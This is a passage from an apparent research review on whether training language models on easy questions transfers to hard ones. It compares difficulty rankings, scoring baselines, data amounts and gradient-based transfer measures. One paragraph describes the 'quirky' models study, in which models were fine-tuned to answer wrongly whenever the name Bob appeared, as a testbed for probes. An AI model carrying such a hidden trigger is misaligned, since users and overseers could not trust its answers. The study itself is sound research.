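Ding and colleagues got much better agreement by asking people directly. They showed each of 50 students ten pairs of questions from GSM8K, ten from ARC and ten from WinoGrande, and asked which question in each pair would be harder for someone with a high-school education. Five students judged each pair. The IRT ranking agreed with the majority on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of WinoGrande pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

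In one ARC pair, the first question was what a thermometer in ice water should read, and the second was what water evaporation most likely helps to form (glaciers). The second had a much higher IRT difficulty rating, 0.97 against 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four of the five judges agreed that it was harder.

For comparison, Kordi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, which corresponds to ordering roughly two pairs in three the same way. The gap between that and 94% has several likely causes. People probably judge an arithmetic problem by more than its number of steps. Ding and colleagues also made the task easier by choosing pairs whose average leaderboard accuracy differed by more than 10 points and leaving out pairs whose IRT ratings were too close to separate.

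A more serious problem is that some of the agreement is built in, because the leaderboard models behind these ratings were chosen to match human judgments. The result shows that difficulty ratings from some group of models resemble people's, not that ratings from models in general do.

The lower figures for ARC and WinoGrande may be due as much to the human rankings as to the models. Several students complained that they could not easily rank those questions, and the instructions told them not to solve the questions and to rely on intuition when unsure. If the students were often guessing, no model's ranking could agree closely with theirs. Still, the GSM8K result suggests that human and model difficulty are closely related, at least on word problems.

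### How the choice of IRT model moves questions between tiers

A model-based ranking also depends on the formula behind it. The most general version that Kordi and colleagues tried has four parameters for each question:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty, as in the Rasch formula. The discrimination a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and d is the upper limit on any model's success rate. When a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

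When questions differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the model's ability. Suppose question A has β = 0 and a = 0.5, and question B has β = 0.5 and a = 2. B has the higher β, and it is harder for a weak model with ability −1, which has a 5% chance of answering B correctly and a 38% chance on A. But a strong model with ability 2 has a 95% chance on B and only 73% on A. This can't happen in the Rasch model, where the question with the higher β is harder for every model. That is convenient for building tiers, but it means assuming that a 1-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight model find the same questions hard.

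Adding a guessing parameter can make an easy question look hard. Suppose models of average ability (θ = 0) answer a question correctly 90% of the time. Under the Rasch model, its difficulty is about −2.2, which is very easy. But a guessing chance of 0.85 and a difficulty of 0.7 also give 90%, and that difficulty is harder than average. Results from weaker and stronger models should help distinguish these explanations, but not if all the models succeed about equally often. When Kordi and colleagues tried a guessing term, it rated some easy questions as too hard for this reason.

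The upper limit causes the opposite error. The questions that no model solved ended up in tiers 4 and 5 of ten, because β has no effect on P when c and d are both 0. In a transfer matrix, this would make the middle tiers look unusually resistant to training, and the hardest tier would be missing questions that belong there.

Ding and colleagues kept the guessing term but dropped the upper limit, reasoning that well-posed problems are solvable in principle. They also assumed that all questions in a dataset discriminate equally well. Neither team is clearly wrong, but "hard" on ARC means something slightly different in the two studies. The difference should be small on GSM8K, which has no answer options to guess from.

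The ranking that Kordi and colleagues chose barely changed when they refitted it on random subsets of the models. This is expected, because even a quarter of their smallest pool is more than 1,000 models. But a random subset has the same mix of strong and weak models as the full set, so the check can't show whether strong models alone, or the subset that Ding and colleagues selected, would produce the same ranking.

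Wrong answer keys could also lower the correlation between human and model difficulty, but Kordi and colleagues found too few in the hardest tiers to explain the weak correlations.

### Difficulty inside the model

Other researchers look for difficulty in a model's activations instead of its answers. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) claim that models encode human-rated difficulty better than model-derived difficulty. They trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the ratings from Ding's benchmark, using activations from before the model starts its answer. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings for contest maths, which come from human contestants, and 0.58 with the ratings for GSM8K, which come from leaderboard models.

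This comparison changes both the source of the ratings and the questions. Contest problems range from arithmetic about cupcakes to Harvard-MIT tournament questions, while GSM8K is all grade-school maths, so differences in difficulty may be harder to detect there. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) removed this confound by training probes to predict either the human rating or the model's own pass rate on the same contest problems.

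| Model | Human rating | Model's own pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The gap survived, but part of it is probably due to noise. The pass rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from only five attempts per problem, and there is little variation to predict when a model solves most problems. Human difficulty can also be partly predicted from a problem's wording, since a simple method based on word frequencies, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.72 to 0.74. A probe might do well by recognising which contest a problem came from. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for olympiad-style problems with annotated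 difficulty, and the same caution applies.

The high numbers do not show that models struggle with the same questions as people. A chess coach can tell which puzzles beginners will fail without failing them too. In the 2026 experiments, predictions of GPT-OSS-20B's own pass rate were better than the human ratings at identifying which problems it would get wrong. The model also wrote longer answers to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

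The correlation between the human ratings and the model difficulty that the probe predicted fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort, where the model reasoned longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human labels may increasingly misdescribe what models find hard. This supports Kordi and colleagues for reasoning models, but 0.65 is fairly substantial agreement, and the models in the 2024 transfer studies were closer to a model that reasons only briefly.

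Model-derived ratings can also go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and fitted new probes at each step. Probes for the human ratings held steady or improved, while probes for the leaderboard ratings got worse by up to half in some layers. This was a single training run of a small model, but it makes sense that a ranking based on older models' mistakes would fit a model less well as it improves.

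### How much of the conflict this explains

If overlap between the easy and hard tiers explains the strong transfer that Hase and colleagues found, transfer should be strongest where human and model difficulty agree least. Their results loosely fit this. SGR was 96% to 100% on ARC and MMLU, where human measures predict IRT difficulty poorly (for MMLU, this is inferred from MMLU-Pro). It was 79% on GSM8K, where the number of reasoning steps predicts IRT difficulty better. But the margins of error are wide, and three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

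Other results from the same study count against the explanation. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, so the tiers can't have been thoroughly mixed. SGR also stayed high when Hase and colleagues sorted the questions by the loss of four small models (Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Persimmon-8B and Llama-1-7B). Transfer therefore persisted under this sorting, at least with a three-way split and without GSM8K, which they left out because of the cost.

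More generally, the three positions don't line up with the source of the difficulty ratings:

| Finding | Difficulty based on people | Difficulty based on models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data is nearly enough | Hase and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | Hase and colleagues |
| Hard data works best | Yang and colleagues | Pikus and colleagues |
| Transfer fades with distance | Ding and colleagues (contest maths) | Kordi and colleagues; Ding and colleagues (GSM8K) |

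Ding's contest maths result is especially hard to reconcile with the overlap argument. If human ratings mixed model-easy and model-hard questions in every tier, the ridge along the diagonal should have disappeared, but it was there. The ratings are based on contestants' performance, which is probably a much better guide to difficulty than word counts or school grades.

Overlap probably inflated SGR somewhat in the experiments that used crude proxies for difficulty, especially on ARC and MMLU, and may explain part of the gap between those results and those of Kordi and colleagues. It can't explain why Pikus and Kordi disagree, because both ranked questions by models' answers.

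Even where overlap inflated the results, easy data may be just as useful for scalable oversight, which depends on which questions people can label. If those questions include many that are hard for the model, training on them is still an inexpensive way to improve it.

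## How the choice of baseline and the width of the gap change the result

The difficulty ranking explains only part of the conflict between the studies. They also judge transfer from test scores in different ways, so the same accuracies can support opposite conclusions.

Suppose a team fine-tunes one copy of a model on easy questions, one on hard questions and one on a random mixture, and then tests every copy on new questions. These accuracies are invented:

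| Model | Easy test questions | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (zero-shot) | 90% | 40% |
| Trained on easy questions | 93% | 46% |
| Trained on hard questions | 91% | 48% |
| Trained on a mixture | 92% | 47% |

Using the SGR of Hase and colleagues, the team would calculate (46 − 40) / (48 − 40) and report that easy data recovered 75% of the gap. Using the gain over zero-shot, as Kordi and colleagues do, it would report that easy training added 6 points on hard questions while hard training added only 1 point on easy ones. Ding and colleagues subtract the score of the mixed copy. With their method, the team would find a ridge, because the easy-trained and hard-trained copies are each one point ahead of the mixed copy on the difficulty they were trained on and one point behind it on the other. Sun and colleagues subtract nothing, so they would compare 46% with 48% and conclude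 that leaving out the hard questions lowers the score only slightly.

All four reports are correct, but the SGR alone would make transfer look strong, and the ridge alone would make it look limited.

The same ratio can be calculated for hard-to-easy transfer. On easy questions, hard data produced (91 − 90) / (93 − 90), or a third, of the gain from easy data. Easy-to-hard transfer therefore looks more than twice as strong as hard-to-easy transfer, at 75% against 33%. Yet in both cases, training on the other difficulty instead of the matching one lowered the score by 2 points. The percentages differ because those 2 points are subtracted from an 8-point gain on hard questions and a 3-point gain on easy ones.

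### Ceilings and floors

The gains of 6 points and 1 point have a similar problem. The untrained model already answers 90% of the easy questions, so training can add at most 10 points there, compared with up to 60 on the hard ones.

One correction is to divide each gain by the room that was left. Strozzi (2026) does this in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, a study of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model that trains on its own checked solutions to text-editing puzzles. Categories of puzzle with low starting scores tend to climb further in raw points, so Strozzi compares the share of headroom that training closed:

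headroom closed = gain / (100 − zero-shot accuracy)

In the invented example, easy-to-hard transfer closes 6/60 of the headroom and hard-to-easy transfer closes 1/10. Both are 10%, and the asymmetry has vanished.

Education researchers have used this ratio, which they call normalised gain, for years, but *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) concludes that it overcorrects for the ceiling and favours groups that start with high scores. A model that goes from 98% to 99% closes half of its headroom, as does one that goes from 40% to 70%. Treating these gains as equal seems to greatly overstate the first.

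The Rasch model gives a third scale, ability (θ). If training raises a model's ability by 0.5 equally for all questions, its accuracy rises from 40% to 52% on one tier, from 90% to 94% on an easier one, and from 2% to 3% on a very hard one. The same gain in ability therefore produces a large gain in accuracy in the middle of the range and a small one at either end. In the invented example, the 6-point gain corresponds to an ability gain of about 0.25, and the 1-point gain to about 0.12. Easy-to-hard transfer is therefore six times as large as hard-to-easy transfer in points, about twice as large in ability, and the same size in headroom.

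I don't think any of these scales is the right one. Psychologists have the same problem with memory experiments. *Discourse on measurement* argues that recall rates can show which memories are stronger but not by how much, so it means little to say that memory faded faster in one condition than in another. Claims that models transfer better in one direction than the other have this weakness whenever they compare gains on easy questions with gains on hard ones.

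Comparisons on the same test questions are safer. The easy-trained copy beat the hard-trained one on the easy questions and lost to it on the hard ones. Both results hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, and so does a fall below the zero-shot baseline. In a transfer matrix, comparing cells within a column is therefore safe, because they share test questions, while comparing cells along a row is risky. The most prominent result of Kordi and colleagues, the fading gains on MMLU-Pro after training on the easiest tier, is a comparison along a row, so part of the decline could come from the hard tiers being hard to improve on by any means. The negative gains don't have this problem, because each compares two scores on the same questions.

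When two models solve almost none of the test problems, their ranking can depend on the measure. In the programming experiment of Sun and colleagues, Code Llama-34B with easy-only training and a reward model solved three of the 100 competition-level problems, while a version trained on all levels solved two. But the easy-trained model's programs passed 10.0% of the test cases on average, compared with 11.3% for the other model's programs. Neither difference is large enough to take seriously.

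### Where the ratio breaks down

SGR assumes that hard training helps. The next table keeps the zero-shot accuracy at 40% and changes the other two scores.

| Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 48% | 75% | Both kinds helped |
| 39% | 38% | 50% | Both kinds did harm |
| 36% | 38% | 200% | Both did harm, and easy data did more |
| 41% | 40.2% | 500% | Hard data did almost nothing |
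| 41% | 39.8% | −500% | Hard data did very slight harm |

In the second row, an experimenter would report that easy data recovered half of the gap, although the model would have done better with no training. The third row is worse, because the SGR rises as easy data does more damage. This could happen in practice, since every model lost accuracy when Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on the official MATH solutions. In the last two rows, changing one score by 0.4 points moves the SGR by a thousand percentage points.

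*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports similar values for a ratio of the same form. The researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. They trained linear probes on easy questions in prompts containing the name Alice, then tested whether the probes could find the right answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts. They measured each probe's score relative to a floor and a ceiling. The floor came from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers.

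Averaged over the datasets, Mallen and colleagues' best method recovered 75% of the difference between floor and ceiling. But on a dataset about authors, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the recovered share ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 (where 1 means full recovery) depending on the method. They kept these extreme values from distorting the overall figure by averaging the underlying scores before taking the ratio.

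Hase and colleagues resampled their test questions and training runs 100,000 times, calculated SGR each time, and averaged the results. If the gain from hard data is small, some resamples will have a denominator close to zero and produce enormous values. This probably explains much of the wide margins of error on StrategyQA and MMLU, which had 427 and 603 hard test questions, compared with 1,588 for ARC. SGR is a reasonable summary when hard data clearly helps, but otherwise the three accuracies are more informative.

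### What each study subtracts

The four baselines answer different questions:

| Study | Score subtracted | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Untrained model, then divided by the gain from hard data | How much of hard data's benefit does easy data give? | Whether the benefit is large |
| Kordi and colleagues | Untrained model | Does training on one tier help on another at all? | Whether matched data would have helped more |
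| Ding and colleagues | Model trained on mixed difficulties | Is one difficulty better than a random mixture? | Whether training helped at all |
| Sun and colleagues | Nothing | Which trained model does best? | How much of the score comes from training |

An untrained model can be a poor baseline for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, Llama-2-70B answered 4.8% of GSM8K problems correctly with no examples and 56.2% with eight. Eight word problems are too few to teach that much arithmetic, so the examples probably showed the model how to lay out its reasoning and state an answer, which easy problems can show as well as hard ones.

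A baseline this low inflates SGR. If a model scores 4% zero-shot on hard problems, 24% after easy examples and 28% after hard ones, its SGR is 83%. If a better prompt raised the zero-shot accuracy to 20% and the other two scores stayed the same, the SGR would fall to 50%. The SGR of 79% on hard GSM8K problems is therefore partly due to the low baseline. This matters less on ARC, because the untrained model already scored 85.9% and ten examples raised it to 91.8%.

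One experiment in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* removes most of this effect. It used grade-school maths problems generated with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was first trained on problems ranging from two to eight operations, and the resulting model, which had already learned the format, served as both the starting point and the baseline. Further training on relatively easy problems improved it on easy test problems and made it worse on harder ones.

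The baseline here also differs from the 2024 one because the starting model had already trained on thousands of easy problems. It therefore had less to gain from more of them, which helps explain why this result looks much worse for easy data. The starting model is closer to Ding's mixed copy than to an untrained model. The test had only 50 problems for each number of operations, so any single score is uncertain by up to 14 points, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any one drop.

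Sun and colleagues don't compare their fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, but their results with examples in the prompt give a rough idea of the starting level. With solved examples in the prompt, Llemma-7B scored between 12.6% and 16.6% on the 500 MATH problems, depending on the examples. After fine-tuning on easy MetaMath solutions, it scored 30.0%. The model had therefore learned something from the easy data, though not necessarily how to solve the hard problems.

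### The missing matched score

Kordi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the claim that easy data is nearly enough. Testing that claim directly requires measuring how much a model gains on the hardest tier after training on other questions from that tier. This gain is the denominator of SGR, and it would appear on the diagonal of their matrix, which they leave blank.

Suppose that training on tier 0 adds nothing on tier 9. If matched training would have added 8 points, the easy data failed to transfer. If matched training would also have added nothing, tier 9 is too hard for the model to improve on with 1,200 examples, and easy data is as good as any other. Only the result missing from the blank cell could show which is true.

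The score from training on tier 8 could stand in for the missing score from training on tier 9. If transfer fades with distance, tier 8 should help with tier 9 slightly less than tier 9's own questions would, so the comparison would make the easy data look slightly better than it should. If the easy data still came out far behind, that would be good evidence against the 2024 claim on the same terms. Kordi and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their matrix contains the numbers for it.

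Even cells below the baseline need to be compared with the results of matched training. If easy training lowers accuracy on hard questions but matched training raises it, Hase and colleagues' claim is false for that benchmark. If both lower it, as with the official MATH solutions, the result is evidence against that kind of fine-tuning and has little to do with difficulty.

### From third grade to college

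Hase and colleagues tested a wide gap, though it gets less attention than their headline figure. They still tested on MMLU's college questions, but replaced the high-school examples in Llama-2-70B's prompt with ARC questions from much lower grades.

| Training examples | SGR on college questions |
|---|---|
| High school (MMLU) | 97% |
| Eighth grade (ARC) | 74% |
| Third grade (ARC) | 57% |

Going from high school to eighth grade questions changes the benchmark as well as the difficulty, so the drop from 97% to 74% has more than one possible cause. The drop from 74% to 57% is a cleaner comparison because both sets of examples come from ARC. The format stayed the same, since ARC and MMLU questions all have four options and the researchers used one prompt template.

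The second drop, from 74% to 57%, is small in percentage points. Ten examples added 8.5 points on the whole MMLU subset. If college examples add about as much on college questions, the drop is 1.4 points, or about nine of the 603 questions. That drop alone could be chance, but the decline also appeared with the other training methods. In an appendix, several models of about the same size also became less accurate on the hard questions of the two reasoning datasets, StrategyQA and GSM8K, as the training examples became easier.

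An SGR of 57% is still impressive for training on questions that eight-year-olds can answer. Some of it may come from seeing the format, because the baseline model has seen no examples.

### Why two tiers hide what ten reveal

A coarse split puts questions of very different difficulty in the same group, which makes the average gap between "easy" and "hard" narrower than it sounds. Suppose that a benchmark has ten tiers, and that training on a tier adds 10 points on other questions from the same tier and one point less for every tier of distance. Suppose also that training on several tiers gives the average of their effects. The SGR on hard questions then depends on where the experimenter draws the lines:

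| What counts as easy and hard | Gain from easy data | Gain from hard data | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half and harder half | 5.0 | 8.4 | 60% |
| Easiest 30% and hardest 30% | 3.0 | 9.1 | 33% |
| Easiest tenth and hardest tenth | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10% |

The same underlying decline looks moderate in the first row and nearly total in the last, so a study with ten tiers should report weaker transfer than a study with two, even on the same data.

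But this explanation must be incomplete. For question length and model loss, Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30% with the hardest 30%, and SGR stayed high. If transfer had declined as steeply as in the invented example, SGR should have been about a third. Either transfer faded more slowly in these experiments than in those of Kordi and colleagues, or question length and model loss separated easy questions from hard ones poorly.

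Training and test questions that are more tiers apart also don't necessarily differ more in difficulty, because Kordi's tiers hold equal numbers of questions and are not equal steps in difficulty. Where many questions are about equally hard, neighbouring tiers may be almost identical, so a distance of five tiers can be a much larger difference in difficulty on one benchmark than on another.

A test set can also lack questions at some difficulties. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that a benchmark can't reliably detect an improvement confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions, however many times the experimenter repeats the test. For example, if a benchmark has no questions between difficulties 0.30 and 0.45, an improvement that affects only difficulties from 0.32 to 0.42 changes none of the answers.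 A benchmark with only grade-school and college questions could therefore completely miss transfer that reaches only nearby difficulties.

### Agreement on the slope, disagreement on the sign

When their results are compared using the same scores and gaps, the two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both have evidence that training on nearby difficulties gives much of the benefit of matched training, and that this benefit shrinks as the gap widens, as Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues both found. On GSM8K, the advantage of matched difficulty in Hase's experiments is a coarse version of the ridge that Ding and colleagues plotted for the same benchmark.

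The two studies' results still differ when the gap in difficulty is widest. Third-grade examples raised Llama-2-70B's accuracy on college questions by more than half as much as college examples did. Kordi's models often fell below their zero-shot accuracy after training on distant tiers. The scoring doesn't explain this difference, because both teams measured change from the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, and rescaling can't turn a gain into a loss.

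The amount of training might change the result, if heavier fine-tuning disturbs more of a model's existing skills. Hase and colleagues generally made about 12 updates when they used QLoRA, and none when they put examples in the prompt. Kordi and colleagues made roughly 750 updates for each MMLU-Pro tier, though with a learning rate 20 times lower.

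## How the amount and mix of training data change which difficulty works best

Hase et al. and Kordi et al. also used different amounts of data and different starting models. Either difference could change which training difficulty works best and help explain why their results conflict over wide difficulty gaps.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-70B, base version | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion weights, already tuned to follow instructions |
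| Training questions | 8 or 10 in the prompt; 160 for QLoRA and for most linear probes | about 76 to 1,200 |
| What training changed | Nothing in the model itself, or small adapters | Every weight |
| Updates | None in the prompt experiments; about 12 with QLoRA | about 50 to 750 |

### What each experiment could teach

A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may know the answer to a question but not give it when asked. An instruction-tuned model has already trained on many questions with good answers. That training has done much of the elicitation that Hase and colleagues think their ten examples achieved.

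On GSM8K, Llama-2-70B solved very few problems before it saw any examples, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved most of them, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues found. Kordi and colleagues therefore measured gains starting from roughly the point where the 2024 examples stopped helping.

Their smallest tiers fit this account. In the two benchmarks that they dropped, about 54 questions taught the models nothing measurable, while ten were enough to improve Llama-2-70B on ARC and MMLU. Ten questions can't contain more science than 54, so the base model was probably gaining something that instruction-tuned models already had. (The benchmarks differ too, so the comparison is rough.)

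Neither team could have taught a model much that it didn't know, and Hase and colleagues weren't trying to. Kordi and colleagues adjusted every weight, which can in principle add knowledge, but their MMLU-Pro answers were only letters. A choice among ten options carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the answers to 1,200 questions carry about 4,000 bits, as much as 500 characters of plain text. That may be enough to teach a model which kinds of option tend to be right, but not much about law or engineering. The maths benchmarks included worked solutions, but only about 132 per tier.

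The 2024 experiments mostly tested elicitation, where difficulty may matter little, and the 2025 experiments tested what a few hundred questions could add after elicitation. Researchers need much more training data to find out which difficulty is best for teaching.

### From 1,000 examples to 128,000

In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, published in May 2026, Siyuan Liu, Tinghong Chen and colleagues varied the amount and difficulty of SFT data together. They first split three datasets into thirds by the length of the worked solutions, assuming that harder problems need longer ones, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems (Math500) for the two maths datasets and on MMLU for the science one.

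| Dataset | Examples per third | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | about 31,000 | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath | about 67,000 | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience | about 67,000 | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

The third of the data that worked best differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. But "easy" meant only the shortest third of each dataset, so one dataset's easy third could be as hard as another's medium third.

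For the main experiment, they therefore used fixed length ranges. They sorted the roughly 3.2 million step-by-step solutions in OpenMath into seven buckets: under 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 4,000, 4,000 to 6,000, 6,000 to 8,000, 8,000 to 12,000, 12,000 to 16,000, and 16,000 to 20,000. They drew 128,000 examples from each bucket and trained on subsets of eight sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 128,000, which made 56 training runs per model.

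Liu and colleagues mainly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one pass through the data in each run. They scored each run by its gain over the model before fine-tuning, averaged over Math500, the 2024 AIME exam and Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems. They averaged results over several attempts per problem, with 32 per problem on AIME, which has few questions.

For a fixed amount of data, the gain rose with difficulty to a peak and then fell. As the amount grew, the peak moved towards harder data. Gains levelled off sooner on easy data than on hard data. The 7B model benefited from a wider range of difficulties than the 1.5B model.

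Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other measures of difficulty. One was the loss of the untrained 1.5B model on the worked solution, divided into seven intervals from 0.4 to 2.2. The other was the failure rate of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct over 32 attempts, divided into four equal intervals.

| Difficulty measure | Best training data when data is scarce | Best training data when data is plentiful |
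|---|---|---|
| Loss of the untrained model | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Failure rate of a 72B model | 0% to 25% | 25% to 50% |

A loss of 0.7 means the model typically gives the next token of the solution a probability of about 50%, and a loss of 1.3 means about 27%. Even with plentiful data, the best problems were those a strong model solved at least half the time. When difficulty was measured by failure rate, the best interval for scarce data was the easiest one available, so the peak was at the edge of the range.

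The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.2-3B trained on the maths data, and with the 1.5B Qwen model trained on OpenScience and tested on MMLU and GPQA. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one model family or on maths.

Each example in the 16,000-token bucket contains more than 16 times as much text as one in the shortest bucket. A team with a fixed computing budget could therefore train on many more easy examples than hard ones, which would make easy data look better than it does in this experiment. The larger datasets also got more training. With 64 examples per update and one pass through the data, 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. The researchers didn't test whether repeating 1,000 hard examples for 2,000 updates would have helped, so the shift in which difficulty works best could come partly from longer training.

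### Why hard data needs more examples

Liu and colleagues explain the shift by two kinds of error. The generalisation gap is the error on new questions of the same kind as the training questions. The extrapolation gap is the extra error caused by differences between the training and test questions. They argue that harder training data increases the generalisation gap, because the model has more to learn, and reduces the extrapolation gap, because the data covers more of what the test requires. More examples reduce the generalisation gap but do not change the extrapolation gap.

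Their best evidence comes from synthetic grade-school problems that use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 23, so 8 × 7 is 10. They fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model that had already learned problems of two to eight operations, using 5,000 or 10,000 problems that all had the same number of operations, and then tested it on problems of two to twenty operations.

Training on easy, six-operation problems made the model worse on hard test problems. Training on hard, 14-operation problems lowered accuracy at every length when data was scarce. The training loss had levelled off, so the model had fitted its training problems, but it hadn't learned to solve new ones of the same length and had lost some of its earlier skill. With more data, the hard problems began to raise accuracy on hard test problems, while the easy ones still added little.

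The theoretical part is an upper limit on the test loss:

test loss ≤ training loss + C × √((KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C × TV

Here n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss. KL measures how far training moves the model from where it started. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of training and test questions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The square-root term stands for the generalisation gap and the last term for the extrapolation gap.

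Suppose C is 1, easy data has a KL of 100 and a TV of 0.4, and hard data has a KL of 1,000 and a TV of 0.1. These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the small terms and the training loss.

| Training data | Limit with 1,000 examples | Limit with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.22 + 0.40 = 0.62 | 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 |
| Hard | 0.71 + 0.10 = 0.81 | 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17 |

Easy data has the lower limit with 1,000 examples and hard data with 100,000. The two are equal at about 2,600.

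This works only because the invented numbers assume that hard data has a larger KL and a smaller TV. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is their interpretation and that the formula doesn't imply it. The second is also doubtful for experiments with separate tiers. If a test covers ten equal tiers and a model trains on one of them, TV is 0.9 whichever tier it is, so only KL would separate the tiers, and it would always favour the easiest. The formula also can't explain why a neighbouring tier transfers better than a distant one, since TV is 1 in both cases. Taken literally, it favours training on a mixture of all ten tiers, for which TV is 0.

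Another experiment supports the generalisation gap explanation. The team tried Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a variant of SFT that weights each token by the probability the model already gives it, so a token with probability 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with probability 0.1. This keeps the model closer to where it started. Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat ordinary SFT when hard data was scarce but did worse when data was plentiful.

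*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) describes a similar switch in a theoretical analysis of the perceptron, a much simpler model that separates two groups with a straight boundary. Points near the boundary count as hard and points far from it as easy. It is best to keep the hard points when data is abundant and the easy ones when data is scarce.

In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) worked out the best strategy for a linear model with N inputs and P labelled examples, where P is much larger than N. It is to train on only the 2N hardest examples. The error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). With 40 inputs and 4,000 examples, the model would train on only 80 of them, and its error would be around 1% instead of 10%, up to constant factors.

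But "abundant" means something different here. Dohmatob's model trains on very few examples picked from a very large pool, while Liu and colleagues found that hard data works best when the model trains on a very large number. The linear model is also trained from scratch, and its hard examples are borderline cases, not long problems. The theory makes it more plausible that the best difficulty depends on the amount of training data, but it doesn't confirm the account of the two gaps.

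### What this predicts for small tiers

The smallest training sets in the 2026 experiment had 1,000 examples, more than a tier contains in five of Kordi's six benchmarks. If the pattern extends to smaller sets, easy or moderately easy data should work best in experiments with a few hundred questions per tier, and training on the hardest tiers should lower accuracy almost everywhere.

Several results fit, including the losses on easy BBH questions after hard training (525 questions per tier) and the poor performance of hard training on Ding's contest maths (at most 425 problems per tier).

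Other results don't fit the two-gap account so well. Kordi and colleagues report that training on harder questions often improved accuracy on hard questions, where the account predicts damage. And when Hase and colleagues trained on 160 GSM8K problems with QLoRA, hard problems prepared the model for hard test problems better than easy ones did. GSM8K's low difficulty may explain the second result. Hase and colleagues found that a 300-token cap on answers was long enough for the hard problems, so all of GSM8K would probably fall in Liu's shortest bucket, where even the "hard" problems are easy enough to learn from a small sample.

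This account also leads to a prediction that nobody has tested with tiers like Kordi's. Losses on easy questions after hard training come from the generalisation gap, so they should fade as the tiers grow, but the failure of easy training on hard questions comes from the extrapolation gap and should persist. With 100,000 questions per tier, the hard-to-easy half of MMLU-Pro's transfer matrix should improve a lot and the easy-to-hard half should stay about the same.

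### Measuring whether one step helps another tier

Transfer can also change during training. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, published in August 2026, Zhikai Ding and Ziyi Ye measured it one update at a time. (Easy2Hard-Bench is the work of a different Ding.) Their measure uses gradients. The gradient g of a tier lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss on that tier would rise if the weight increased. A training step on tier j moves the weights against g_j:

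new weights = old weights − η × g_j

where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on tier i by −η × (g_i · g_j), where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step on tier j also reduces the loss on tier i. If it is negative, the step makes tier i worse.

Ding and Ye divide this by the effect that a step on tier i would have on itself:

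Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

A Relative Transfer of 1 means that training on tier j helps tier i as much as training on tier i does, and 0.5 means it helps half as much.

Relative Transfer is asymmetric only because it divides by the squared gradient norm of the target tier. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the easy tier is (1, 0), and the gradient of the hard tier is (1.5, 2.6). The sum g_i · g_j is 1.5 in either order, so a hard step reduces the easy loss by as much as an easy step reduces the hard loss. But Relative Transfer is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5 from hard to easy and 1.5 / 9, or about 0.17, from easy to hard, so the hard tier looks nine times as useful because its gradient is larger.

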